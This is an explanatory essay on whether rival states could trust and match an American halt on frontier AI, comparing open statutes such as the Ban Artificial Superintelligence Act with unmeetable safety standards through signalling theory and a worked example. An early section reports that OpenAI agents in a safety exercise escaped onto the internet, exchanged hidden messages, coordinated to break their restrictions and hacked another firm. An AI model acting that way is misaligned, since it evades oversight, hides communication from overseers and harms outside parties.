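# Open AI Pauses and Halts Through Safety Standards: Which Can Rival States Trust, Verify and Match?

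## What is the difference between halting AI openly and halting it through safety standards?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building stronger ones. A government could stop that work on its own territory through an explicit halt, which is a law that openly aims to stop a defined kind of AI development and forbids it. It could also set a safety requirement that no developer can currently meet. This would be a de facto halt, because development would stop without any law declaring a stop. Either halt might idle the same laboratories, but a foreign government deciding whether to stop its own laboratories may see the two very differently.

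### Why some people want a halt, and why two states matter most

Calls to halt AI development came before any bill. In 2023, an open letter asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs did not act. A 2025 statement went further and called for a prohibition on superintelligence, roughly AI that surpasses human thinking in every area, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports building it. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a Senate bill, quotes both texts as reasons to legislate.

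These calls stem partly from fear of misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and partly from fear that developers will lose control of what they build. An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 illustrates the second fear. More than a thousand of the company's AI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of hidden messages and coordinated to break the restrictions on them, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* adds that the agents were taking part in a safety exercise and hacked another firm, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. The senator's office is campaigning for a ban and chooses its evidence to support one, but it also points out that Meta,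 OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised in writing to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. Many people remain unpersuaded, and some regard talk of an AI apocalypse as another way to advertise the product.

Most of the developers at or near the frontier are American or Chinese, and President Donald Trump describes the relation between the two countries as a race. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. The size of that lead matters a good deal to whether a halt is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly says that countries that harness AI will shape the scientific, economic and geopolitical course of the century. It also reports early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development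 of AI, and expects this to intensify competition. If that is right, a state that stops alone loses more than a few months of product launches, because its rival's progress may compound during the halt.

### How a safety standard becomes a halt

The de facto route, halting AI through safety standards, starts from affirmative safety, the rule that developers must show a system is safe before they may build or release it. The physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent advocate of halting superintelligence, bases his case on this rule. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, a write-up of his argument, compares AI with drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose makers must convince independent experts that the benefits justify the risks. Tegmark argues that such standards put the burden of proof on the seller and do not ban the technology.

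The developer has to hand over a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a frontier model, it might claim that the model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, or that the developer would catch the model if it tried to evade its restrictions. The developer would support each claim with test results and an argument that those tests are good enough to establish it.

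Suppose a legislature forbids anyone to train a model above a certain size without a licence, and tells an agency to refuse the licence unless the safety case succeeds. A developer applies. Its tests show how earlier models behaved while being tested, but the agency needs to know how a stronger model that does not exist yet will behave in use. The developer has no accepted method for predicting this from its tests, so the agency rejects the application. It rejects the next developer's too, because the method requires scientific progress that one company cannot achieve just by being diligent. After a few rounds nobody is training large models, although no official has ordered a halt.

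Whether this happens depends on how much proof the agency requires, so the same statute could lead to a halt under some officials and many licences under others. The OpenAI incident suggests that a strict agency would have good reason to refuse a licence, since a company that took two weeks to discover a mass escape could hardly promise to catch the next one. But an agency that accepted passing results on standard tests might license every applicant.

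It depends also on who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the chief executive of Anthropic proposes a regime modelled on aviation. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold, a limit stated as the number of calculations used to train a model. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that it found to present unacceptable risks. Under that last provision a model about which the testers can reach no firm conclusion goes ahead. Under affirmative safety it does not. While the science of testing is immature a great many results will be inconclusive, so this choice of default may decide more than the tests do. (Amodei also writes that models should face blocking if they fail to meet "high standards of safety", which a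 strict regulator could read as affirmative safety under another name.)

Slow approval can have some of the same effect as refusal. Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, in part because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. An AI agency that took that long to approve models would hold back many generations of them. This would be a severe form of pacing, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without necessarily stopping.

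The requirement must also apply before training begins. If it applies only at release, a company that fails to meet it can still use the model in-house and train a successor with its help, so frontier AI would keep advancing while customers saw a halt.

### Two things that "opaque" can mean

People who prefer a statute sometimes object that a halt by safety standard is opaque. This can mean that outsiders cannot read the rule, or that the state has not declared that the rule is meant to stop development. A state can be open about both, only one, or neither, which gives four combinations.

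| | Stopping is the declared aim | Stopping is not the declared aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone can read the rule** | A legislated ban | A published standard that nobody can meet |
| **Outsiders cannot read the rule** | A private undertaking given only to the rival | An unpublished licensing practice |

Members of Congress proposed several legislated bans in 2026. The official purpose of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, is "to impose a moratorium" on building new data centers until Congress legislates against the dangers of AI. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna's plan of late September includes a temporary ban on recursive AI. The first proposal targets buildings and the second a method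 of research, but both are clearly different from routine product regulation.

The stated purpose of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, is to have the Energy Department set up an evaluation programme. According to Reason (2025), developers of advanced AI would have to submit their models to the department for testing and approval before deployment. If the department then set a standard that no model could meet, releases would stop, though training might not, for the reason just given. A Chinese official could not tell from the statute whether Congress had wanted that result, or would be pleased or embarrassed by it.

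Under an unpublished licensing practice, officials also withhold the text of the standards. They tell companies in confidence what to test and when they may release a model, and outsiders see only that it came out late or not at all. The closest real case is the federal framework for testing leading models before release, which the Trump administration was declining to publish in November 2026.

The private promise is an older diplomatic device. In 1962 the Kennedy administration assured the Soviet government that American missiles would leave Turkey, and both sides kept the assurance secret. An American president might similarly promise China's leader that American labs will train no model above a given size for a year. The president would state the aim outright to China, but voters, legislators and the labs' own engineers might hear nothing about it.

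The legislated ban is the only one of these combinations that is an explicit halt in the sense defined above. The published standard and the unpublished practice can both produce a de facto halt. The private undertaking is neither, because no law declares the stop and no unmet requirement causes it. The complaint that safety standards are opaque is therefore only half right. A standard can be published in full and still leave a rival without a statement of its purpose.

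### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The fullest American attempt at an explicit halt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Senate bill S. 5493. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, and released the text on September 23, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

The core of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a permanent prohibition on developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines this as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), set a lower threshold for the first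 definition. It covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Many models could match human performance without exceeding it, so a state that wanted to copy the ban would have to know which threshold it was copying.

Beyond its core provision, the bill has a wider ban on what it calls superintelligence precursor characteristics, which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even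 one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that this would outlaw what frontier labs already build, because the sponsors themselves said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article is a hostile opinion piece, but the wording it quotes strongly supports the objection. If the sponsors describe current models correctly, the precursor clause is itself a halt on frontier AI, and a broader one than the clause called a pause.

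That pause covers advanced AI systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 317 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need twelve days. The pause would start at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

After that, a licensing regime takes over. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, Stan reports, and would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Depending on the rules it wrote, companies might get their charters within months, or the department might demand proof that nobody could supply.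 In the second case, a de facto halt would replace the explicit one, and laboratories would notice little difference. One bill can therefore contain both kinds of halt, and a rival who trusted the declared pause would still have to guess what rules would follow it.

Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Reason adds that the criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

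The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, and the new department would work on this with the State Department. Sanders and Casar also list allied coordination and export controls as ways to pursue that goal. The domestic pause would not wait for any of these measures. Casar acknowledged that people inside and outside the tech industry object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI companies, also objects to the US acting alone. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but opposes a permanent and unilateral ban.

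Congress has not passed the bill, which was always unlikely to get through a Republican-controlled legislature. In November, Casar was already talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that might attract some Republicans in the next Congress. If the current bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it to try again.

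### Two questions about the rival

Supporters and opponents of the bill have mostly not addressed each other's arguments about China. Sanders thinks Trump and Xi could negotiate a treaty, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear arms. But Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that one of the main arguments against sweeping restrictions has been that the United States would slow down while China carried on.

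Sanders's comparison concerns whether an open halt helps a rival to reciprocate, that is, to believe the halt, check it and adopt one of its own, while the objection concerns whether an open halt invites the rival to race ahead. A good answer to the first question does not settle the second, because officials in Beijing could be convinced that American laboratories had stopped and, for that reason, decide to spend more on their own.

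## What makes one state's halt believable to another?

Officials in Beijing would have to decide whether American laboratories had stopped and whether the American government meant to keep them stopped. Inspectors and satellites can help them check the laboratories, but intentions are harder to judge, because a government that planned to resume after three months would make the same speeches as one that planned to wait for years. Scholars of international relations have worked on this problem since the 1960s, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. Their usual answer is the costly signal, an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking it.

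### From binding oneself to costly signals

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a party can gain by giving up some of its own freedom. A company, for instance, benefits from being open to lawsuits, because nobody would lend to it if no court could force it to repay. A state that halts AI development in the hope that a rival will do the same is roughly in the position of a borrower that no court can force to repay. It wants the rival to give up something valuable now in exchange for its own restraint over years, and no court will hold it to the bargain.

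In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis separated signals from indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on shared understanding, such as a president's announcement of a halt, and a liar can send it as easily as anyone else. An index is evidence that the observer thinks is too closely tied to the sender's real abilities or intentions to be easy to fake. A data center that draws almost no power for months is closer to an index, although the state could have moved the work to another building.

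Governments nevertheless rely on signals that prove very little. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, quotes Jervis, who found this puzzling. John F. Kennedy's moves in the Berlin crisis of 1961 required little sacrifice and hardly improved the American military position, and his naval blockade of Cuba a year later could have been a bluff.

Formal theory partly explains why one state believes another's signals. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands, which means ensuring that they will suffer if they later reverse course. They typically do this by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, a punishment Fearon calls an audience cost. Leaders can also sink costs by spending something up front, as when they mobilize troops. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either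 kind of signal.

Quek noticed that these two ways differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining the possibilities gives four kinds of cost.

| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Payment depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays at the time** | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| **Sender pays afterwards** | Installment costs | Tied-hands costs |

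Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Reducible costs are those that the sender recovers, wholly or partly, if it does what it said it would. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy evacuated military families from the American base at Guantánamo, which was a nuisance but would have made a war less painful. Just before Nikita Khrushchev wrote to propose a peaceful settlement, he received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties.

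### Why restraint is harder to signal than resolve

Those examples all concern threats, whereas a halt has to reassure. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) modelled when a state can persuade a distrustful rival that it wants to cooperate. His central condition is that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. If that holds, a trustworthy state can look for a gesture that it would risk making but an untrustworthy state would not. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support.

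Finding such a gesture may be difficult, however. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal need only harm a dishonest sender, and that threats often meet this standard. A leader who will fight loses nothing by staking his reputation on a threat to do so. Restraint usually harms the honest sender too, because a state that cuts its forces becomes more vulnerable even if it has no hostile plans. Similarly, even a sincere American halt on AI would cause the United States to lose ground to every country that carried on. Sincere governments therefore hesitate to make large gestures, while small ones are easy for insincere governments to copy.

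Yoder also doubts that voters will enforce a promise of restraint. Voters tend to be hawkish toward rivals, so they may not punish a leader for taking back a concession, and experiments have found that assurances create weaker audience costs than threats do, or none. An American president who ended a halt by declaring the country back in the race with China could expect considerable public approval. Allies might object, but their objections would matter only if they had wanted the halt, Washington needed them, and they had somewhere else to turn. Yoder notes that Fearon himself thought tying hands suited a short crisis better than a long relationship, since leaders and circumstances change. This is a problem for advocates of a statute, who would like to treat a public promise as its main source of credibility.

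Whether a halt is believable also depends on its timing. Yoder argues that cooperation under pressure predicts little, because a state may cooperate while it is weak or constrained and stop once the constraint is gone. Suppose American developers were waiting a year for power plants to supply their next data centers. A one-year halt would barely slow them, and Beijing would be right to ignore it. Beijing could learn far more from a halt adopted just as the developers were ready to train much stronger models, but that halt would also be much harder to get through Congress.

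Yoder's last obstacle is ambiguity about motive. China may be pushing into the South China Sea for natural resources, military position, control of shipping or national pride, and the United States cares much more about some of these than others. A strict AI safety standard raises the same difficulty. Legislators might want it to protect consumers, to shield established companies from competitors or to restrain a dangerous technology, and only the last motive would give a rival much evidence about whether the government would hold back in a race.

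According to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that domestic policies often build trust better than arms reductions, because they reveal a state's intentions without opening it to exploitation. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, could release Soviet dissidents without making his country easier to attack. An AI halt is domestic law in form, but as with an arms cut, how much a state loses by it depends heavily on whether its rival halts too. The argument applies much better to safety rules that Washington would want whatever China did, such as incident reporting. Those rules could show that a government takes the dangers seriously, which might make a later halt more believable.

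The declared aim has another advantage that does not depend on voters. *Costly Concealment*, a 2022 article with a formal model, argues that friendly words can have value because keeping up a cooperative public line while secretly preparing a hostile policy is a burden on a state. A government that secretly funded a laboratory after declaring a halt would have to hide it from legislators, auditors and its own diplomats, while a government that had only required AI to be safe would have less to hide, because it never promised to stop.

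### What a statute and a standard each cost

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's technology policy centre CSET, applied the four kinds of cost to AI. Its categories help to show what each form of halt would cost a government, though the brief does not discuss halts.

| Kind of cost | CSET's examples | Statute that declares a halt | Safety standard that nobody can meet |
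|---|---|---|---|
| **Tied hands** | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies | Leaders have publicly promised a stop | Leaders have publicly promised safety |
| **Sunk** | Licensing and registration, testing facilities | The political effort of passing it, new enforcement bodies | Testing facilities, licensing staff |
| **Installment** | Sustained verification, accounting for chips in data centers | Lost progress and revenue while the halt lasts | The same losses while no developer passes |
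| **Reducible** | More interpretable models, commitments to help develop AI investment standards | Few | Safety research that pays off once developers pass |

The largest cost of a halt is the same under a statute or a safety standard, because idle laboratories lose progress and revenue every month either way. This is an installment cost, and Quek distinguishes installments that the sender cannot escape from those it can stop paying. A halt's installments are the second kind, since the government can end the halt. Quek observes that such a signal may need tied hands to support it. A statute can help with this, because leaders who restart development under it must openly abandon its stated purpose. Under a safety standard, officials can approve the next application and truthfully say that the system is working as they always intended.

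CSET's sunk costs are less useful for distinguishing a government that wants to halt from one that wants to race. A racing government might willingly pay for licensing offices and testing facilities, because reliable models sell better and are more useful to armies. Reducible costs, such as spending on interpretability, could even mislead a rival, because the government recovers the money when its models pass their tests and development resumes. Such spending is therefore better evidence that a government wants to build AI safely than that it wants to stop building it.

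If voters are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a halt, a statute must carry some other political risk for the leader who signs it. The dissertation *Getting Your Message Across* argues that policymakers look at whether the other side's leaders have risked their own political position by reducing their control over domestic politics. A president who signs a halt into law gives Congress a say in when development resumes, whereas a president who relies on an agency may be able to replace its head. How much control the president loses in each case depends on how easily the halt can be reversed.

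Companies also send signals, whether or not their government wants them to. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that some signals are unintentional and that matching public and private messages can be especially powerful. If laboratories kept hiring and ordering chips during a halt, a rival state would reasonably wonder what they were expecting. This would be a problem for a halt imposed by statute, but a worse one for a halt under a safety standard, because every developer would have a legitimate reason to prepare for the day it meets the standard.

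### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these differences could be decisive. Suppose the halting state is either a restrainer, which will stay halted, or a racer, which will resume when that suits it. The rival initially puts the chance that it faces a restrainer at 0.3. It thinks restrainers pass an open statute with probability 0.5 and racers with probability 0.05. It also thinks restrainers adopt a tough safety standard with probability 0.5 and racers with probability 0.4, since racers have other reasons to want safe products.

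Now imagine 1,000 such states, of which 300 are restrainers and 700 are racers.

| What the rival sees | Restrainers who do this | Racers who do this | Chance that the state is a restrainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **An open statute** | 150 | 35 | 150/185 = 0.81 |
| **A tough standard** | 150 | 280 | 150/430 = 0.35 |

Bayes' rule multiplies the rival's initial odds that the state is a restrainer by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a restrainer is than a racer to send the signal. The rival starts with odds of 3 to 7. The statute has a ratio of 10 and the standard a ratio of 1.25, so the standard barely changes the rival's belief.

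Whether the rival also halts depends on what it stands to gain or lose. Suppose it gets 4 points if both states halt, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it halts alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because the rival's best outcome is mutual restraint and only fear of the other side prevents it. Let *p* be the probability the rival assigns to the other state halting. On average, halting gives the rival 4*p*, and racing gives it 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Halting is better only if 4*p* > *p* + 2, so *p* must exceed 2/3.

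If the rival's belief in the other state's halt is 0.81, halting is worth 3.24 points to it and racing 2.81, so it halts. After the safety standard, halting is worth only 1.40 points and racing 2.35, so the rival keeps racing, even though the two laws might have idled exactly the same laboratories.

This result depends on how often a racer would send each signal. Restrainers are equally likely to choose either form, so the whole gap comes from the difference between the racer's probabilities of 0.05 and 0.4. If racers passed open statutes with a probability of 0.15, belief would reach only 0.59 and the statute would fail too. The statute starts to fail at a probability of about 0.11. Nobody has measured this probability for AI, and Yoder's doubts about audience costs are one reason to set it higher than 0.05. Another is that a legislature might pass a ban in a panic after an accident, or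 write one that forbids only what nobody planned to do.

The probability of 0.4 for the standard can be disputed in the other direction. A racer would be very unlikely to adopt a standard that stopped its own laboratories for long, but it might well adopt one that merely looked strict. The rival cannot tell which it has seen on the first day, but it can learn later. Suppose that each year in which the agency refuses every application is twice as likely under a restrainer as under a racer. The rival's belief that it faces a restrainer would rise from 0.35 to 0.52 after one such year and to 0.68 after two, just enough for the rival to halt. On these assumptions, the statute's advantage is speed, which matters a great deal if two years is long enough for the rival to pull ahead.

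The rival's choice also depends on the payoffs. If the rival lost 4 points by halting alone, instead of getting 0, it would need to put the probability of the other state's halt at 0.86 or more before halting itself, and even the statute would not make it that confident. If racing alone were worth 5 points, more than mutual restraint, the rival would race no matter how firmly it believed in the halt.

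### How people respond to costly signals in experiments

The example assumes that the rival responds by calculation. Quek tested how people actually respond, in four experiments with 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. All participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each experiment attached one of the four kinds of cost to the threat and randomly set it at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale running up to "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

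| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tied hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Installment** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost was no better than none for three of the four kinds. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. The result for small costs fits Fearon's conjecture that half-hearted signals can reveal weakness, because a determined sender would have accepted a larger cost. A halt with generous exemptions might also be read as weakness. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 was not statistically significant. Quek takes this as a sign that people discount future payments. That would make a newly announced halt less convincing, since most of its costs are still to come.

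With a cost of 0, all four experiments described the same situation, a threat that cost X nothing either way, yet the average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the full effect of a high cost for every kind of cost except reducible costs. The wording alone evidently mattered a good deal, so the table doesn't show that tied hands are more convincing than sunk costs. The participants were also judging a threat of war by an unnamed country, and promises of restraint might work differently.

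An earlier experiment by Quek (2016) is more discouraging. Participants played a game in which some senders had more resolve than others. The resolved senders were more likely to sink costs, so doing so was evidence of resolve, but receivers were just as likely to give way when senders sank no costs.

The most relevant work on conciliatory signals is *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019), which reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. People with different outlooks drew different lessons from costly concessions. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds, so the signals pushed doves and hawks further apart.

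If Chinese officials are at all similar, a rival's starting belief of 0.3 may hide serious disagreement among them. An official who began at 0.6 would reach 0.94 after the statute in the example. One who began at 0.1 would reach only 0.53, even after giving the statute its full weight, and would still prefer to race. If that second official thought the statute was probably a trick and treated it as only twice as likely to come from a restrainer, they would reach just 0.18. The rival's response would depend on which official had more influence.

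Discussion with advisers might not help leaders much in judging whether a rival's halt is real. Kertzer describes a large experiment in which groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their views less after new information. The experiment concerned resolve, not reassurance, but it may still be relevant because national leaders also tend to make such decisions in groups.

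### Could a private explanation work instead?

A statute gets much of its supposed credibility from being public. *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) explains why secrecy can sometimes make an assurance credible too. It considers leaders who want to reassure an enemy but face strong opposition at home. If such a leader makes a private concession, the enemy could reveal it and domestic opponents could then punish the leader, a risk the leader cannot control. An assurance may therefore be credible even if giving it required no sacrifice, because it gives the enemy a way to hurt the leader politically.

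Yarhi-Milo applies the theory to Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China in 1972 and to the Israeli-Palestinian talks that led to the first Oslo accord in 1993. Nixon told Chinese leaders privately that the United States would not support Taiwanese independence and that he hoped to establish full relations in his second term. Taiwan had powerful supporters in Nixon's party, so these assurances would have hurt him badly if they had become public.

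An American president could try something similar with a safety standard. The government would publish a rule that no developer could currently meet, without saying that its purpose was to stop frontier development. The president would tell China's leader that in confidence, and China could read the rule for itself. If the message leaked, it would embarrass the president. Opponents would accuse the president of secretly surrendering the lead to Beijing, and developers would have new grounds to challenge the rule in court.

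Exposure has to threaten a leader who wants to keep racing as well as one who wants to halt. But a president who gave the assurance falsely, while American laboratories carried on in secret, could answer the scandal by saying that he had fooled the Chinese and protected the country's lead. Many of the voters most likely to be angry about a secret halt would forgive that deception, so exposure would do the least political damage to the kind of leader it is supposed to deter.

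China would also need proof. After the Kennedy administration secretly agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey, the Soviet ambassador brought Robert Kennedy a letter recording the deal. Kennedy handed it back and, according to the ambassador's report, said the document could damage his political career if it ever became public. An assurance about AI would lose most of its credibility if a president similarly refused to put it in writing.

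A president who secretly promised a halt might not be able to guarantee it. Agency staff who did not know about the promise would keep judging applications on the evidence, and might eventually approve one. Telling them would mean that many people soon knew the secret. The president could more easily keep a narrower promise not to weaken the standard or press the agency to approve anyone. Even this would bind only that president, and a successor might never hear of it.

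In the worked example, the safety standard left the rival's belief at 0.35. To raise it above 2/3, a private explanation would have to be about 3.7 times as likely to come from a restrainer as from a racer. A written assurance from a president with much to lose might be enough, but an unrecorded remark at a summit probably would not. The method also depends on a halt being unpopular, since otherwise exposure would do the president little harm. It therefore best suits a president who could not get a statute through Congress.

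## Is a legislated halt harder to reverse than an agency standard?

A public commitment constrains a government only to the extent that it is hard to reverse. Formally, a statute is much harder to reverse than an agency standard, since only Congress can repeal it, while an agency can rewrite its own rules. In American practice since 2025, the difference has been smaller. The president left one famous statute unenforced for a year, and the Commerce Department imposed and lifted a restriction on two leading AI models in less than three weeks.

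### How to undo each form

To repeal a statute, both chambers of Congress must pass a bill and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (Ragusa and Birkhead, 2015) catalogued major repeals from 1877 to 2012, modelled how long laws survive, and found that repeal was most likely when the majority party was ideologically united and had just spent a long time in the minority. Even those conditions may not be enough. Republicans held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Affordable Care Act and won both chambers and the White House, but failed in 2017 to repeal most of it, as *Congress in Reverse* (2020) recounts. Ragusa and Birkhead also found that Congress often repeals wartime laws soon after the war. A halt passed in alarm after an AI accident might likewise be repealed once the alarm faded.

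An agency that wants to rescind a binding rule must generally repeat the steps it took to make it. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments, issues a final rule and waits at least 30 days before the change takes effect (Bowers and Sheffner 2021, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*). If someone sues, a court asks whether the agency had good reasons, addressed the facts behind the old rule and considered those who had relied on it. An agency that had rejected every safety case for two years would therefore have to explain why weaker evidence was now good enough.

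Agencies can bypass this procedure, and the second Trump administration has often done so. An agency that claims "good cause" can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and take comments afterwards. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count in which about 31% of final rules from late January to July 2025 skipped notice and comment. Courts can overturn such rules, but often too late. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency used an interim rule to delay emissions deadlines for steel plants, and in December it issued a final version. In July 2026 an appeals court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot. A laboratory that resumed work under such a rule could train a stronger model well before a court decided whether the rule was lawful.

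Rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function" are also exempt from notice and comment. In 2026 a federal court refused to apply this exemption to changes to immigration appeals, partly because the government's argument would have covered almost any immigration rule. An AI standard adopted as part of a negotiation with Beijing would fit the exemption better. The more openly an agency linked its standard to China, the easier it might be to cancel the standard without notice and comment.

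An agency can also leave a rule in place and stop enforcing it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era set of export controls, and planned to rescind it. A year later the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that the announcement itself counted as a rule that Congress should have had a chance to review, but the decision came a year after the announcement.

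Guidance documents are even easier to change. Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* notes that an agency can usually rescind them without notice and comment. If a binding rule requires "adequate evidence" of safety but guidance specifies which tests are adequate, the agency could relax the halt without changing the rule. It could also give one developer a waiver, or its examiners could start accepting arguments they used to reject.

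| Way to end the halt | Who has to act | What a foreign government could see |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeal of the statute** | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber | The bill, the debate and the votes, before anything changes |
| **Refusal to enforce the statute** | The president | A public order, if there is one, but perhaps not the private assurances behind it |
| **Ordinary rulemaking** | The agency, subject to the courts | The proposal and the reasons, at least 30 days ahead |
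| **Interim final rule** | The agency, subject to the courts | The new rule, on the day it takes effect |
| **Revised guidance** | The agency | The new text, if the agency publishes it |
| **Waiver for one developer** | An official | Possibly nothing, unless the developer announces it |
| **Easier judgement of evidence** | The examiners | Approvals, without a clear reason for them |

Congress could make some of these routes harder. Bowers and Sheffner point out that it can set the procedure an agency must follow to change a rule, or forbid the agency to spend money on changing it. A safety standard with that protection would be nearly as hard to rescind openly as a statute, though examiners could still enforce it more leniently.

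### Do legislatures make promises more credible?

Many political scientists would expect a foreign government to trust a statute more than an agency standard. In *Democratic Commitments* (2000), Lisa Martin argued that when a legislature has a regular part in international cooperation, the state's promises become more credible and it cooperates more. According to Alm and Burkhart's review of the book, American attempts to use food aid for long-term commitments failed when Congress did not support them, while European countries whose parliaments joined negotiations early, such as Denmark, were better at carrying out what they had agreed. The reviewers praise the historical cases but note that little of the data was original.

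Cowhey (1993), in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment*, argues that domestic politics can hold leaders to a commitment even when international circumstances do not, and that it affects how well other countries can monitor them. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, addresses the long-standing worry that democracies make poor partners because voters change their minds. He found that alliances between democracies have lasted longer than other alliances. This is somewhat reassuring for America's allies, but it doesn't apply to China, which is neither an ally nor a democracy. IGCC, a University of California research institute, doubts that even allies are reassured so easily, because the NATO members most exposed to Russia are also the most sceptical that the others would defend them.

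The largest body of evidence comes from Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, which compares 7,966 American agreements in force between 1982 and 2012. Some were treaties, which need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The rest were executive agreements, most of which presidents conclude under their own powers or under broad authority that Congress has already granted. The treaties lasted significantly longer, even after Nyarko allowed for other differences. Koremenos (2019) explains in a response that Nyarko counted an agreement as surviving until it dropped out of the official list, *Treaties in Force*. That list could still include an agreement that a government had stopped keeping, much as the federal code still contained the Diffusion Rule after officials had abandoned it.

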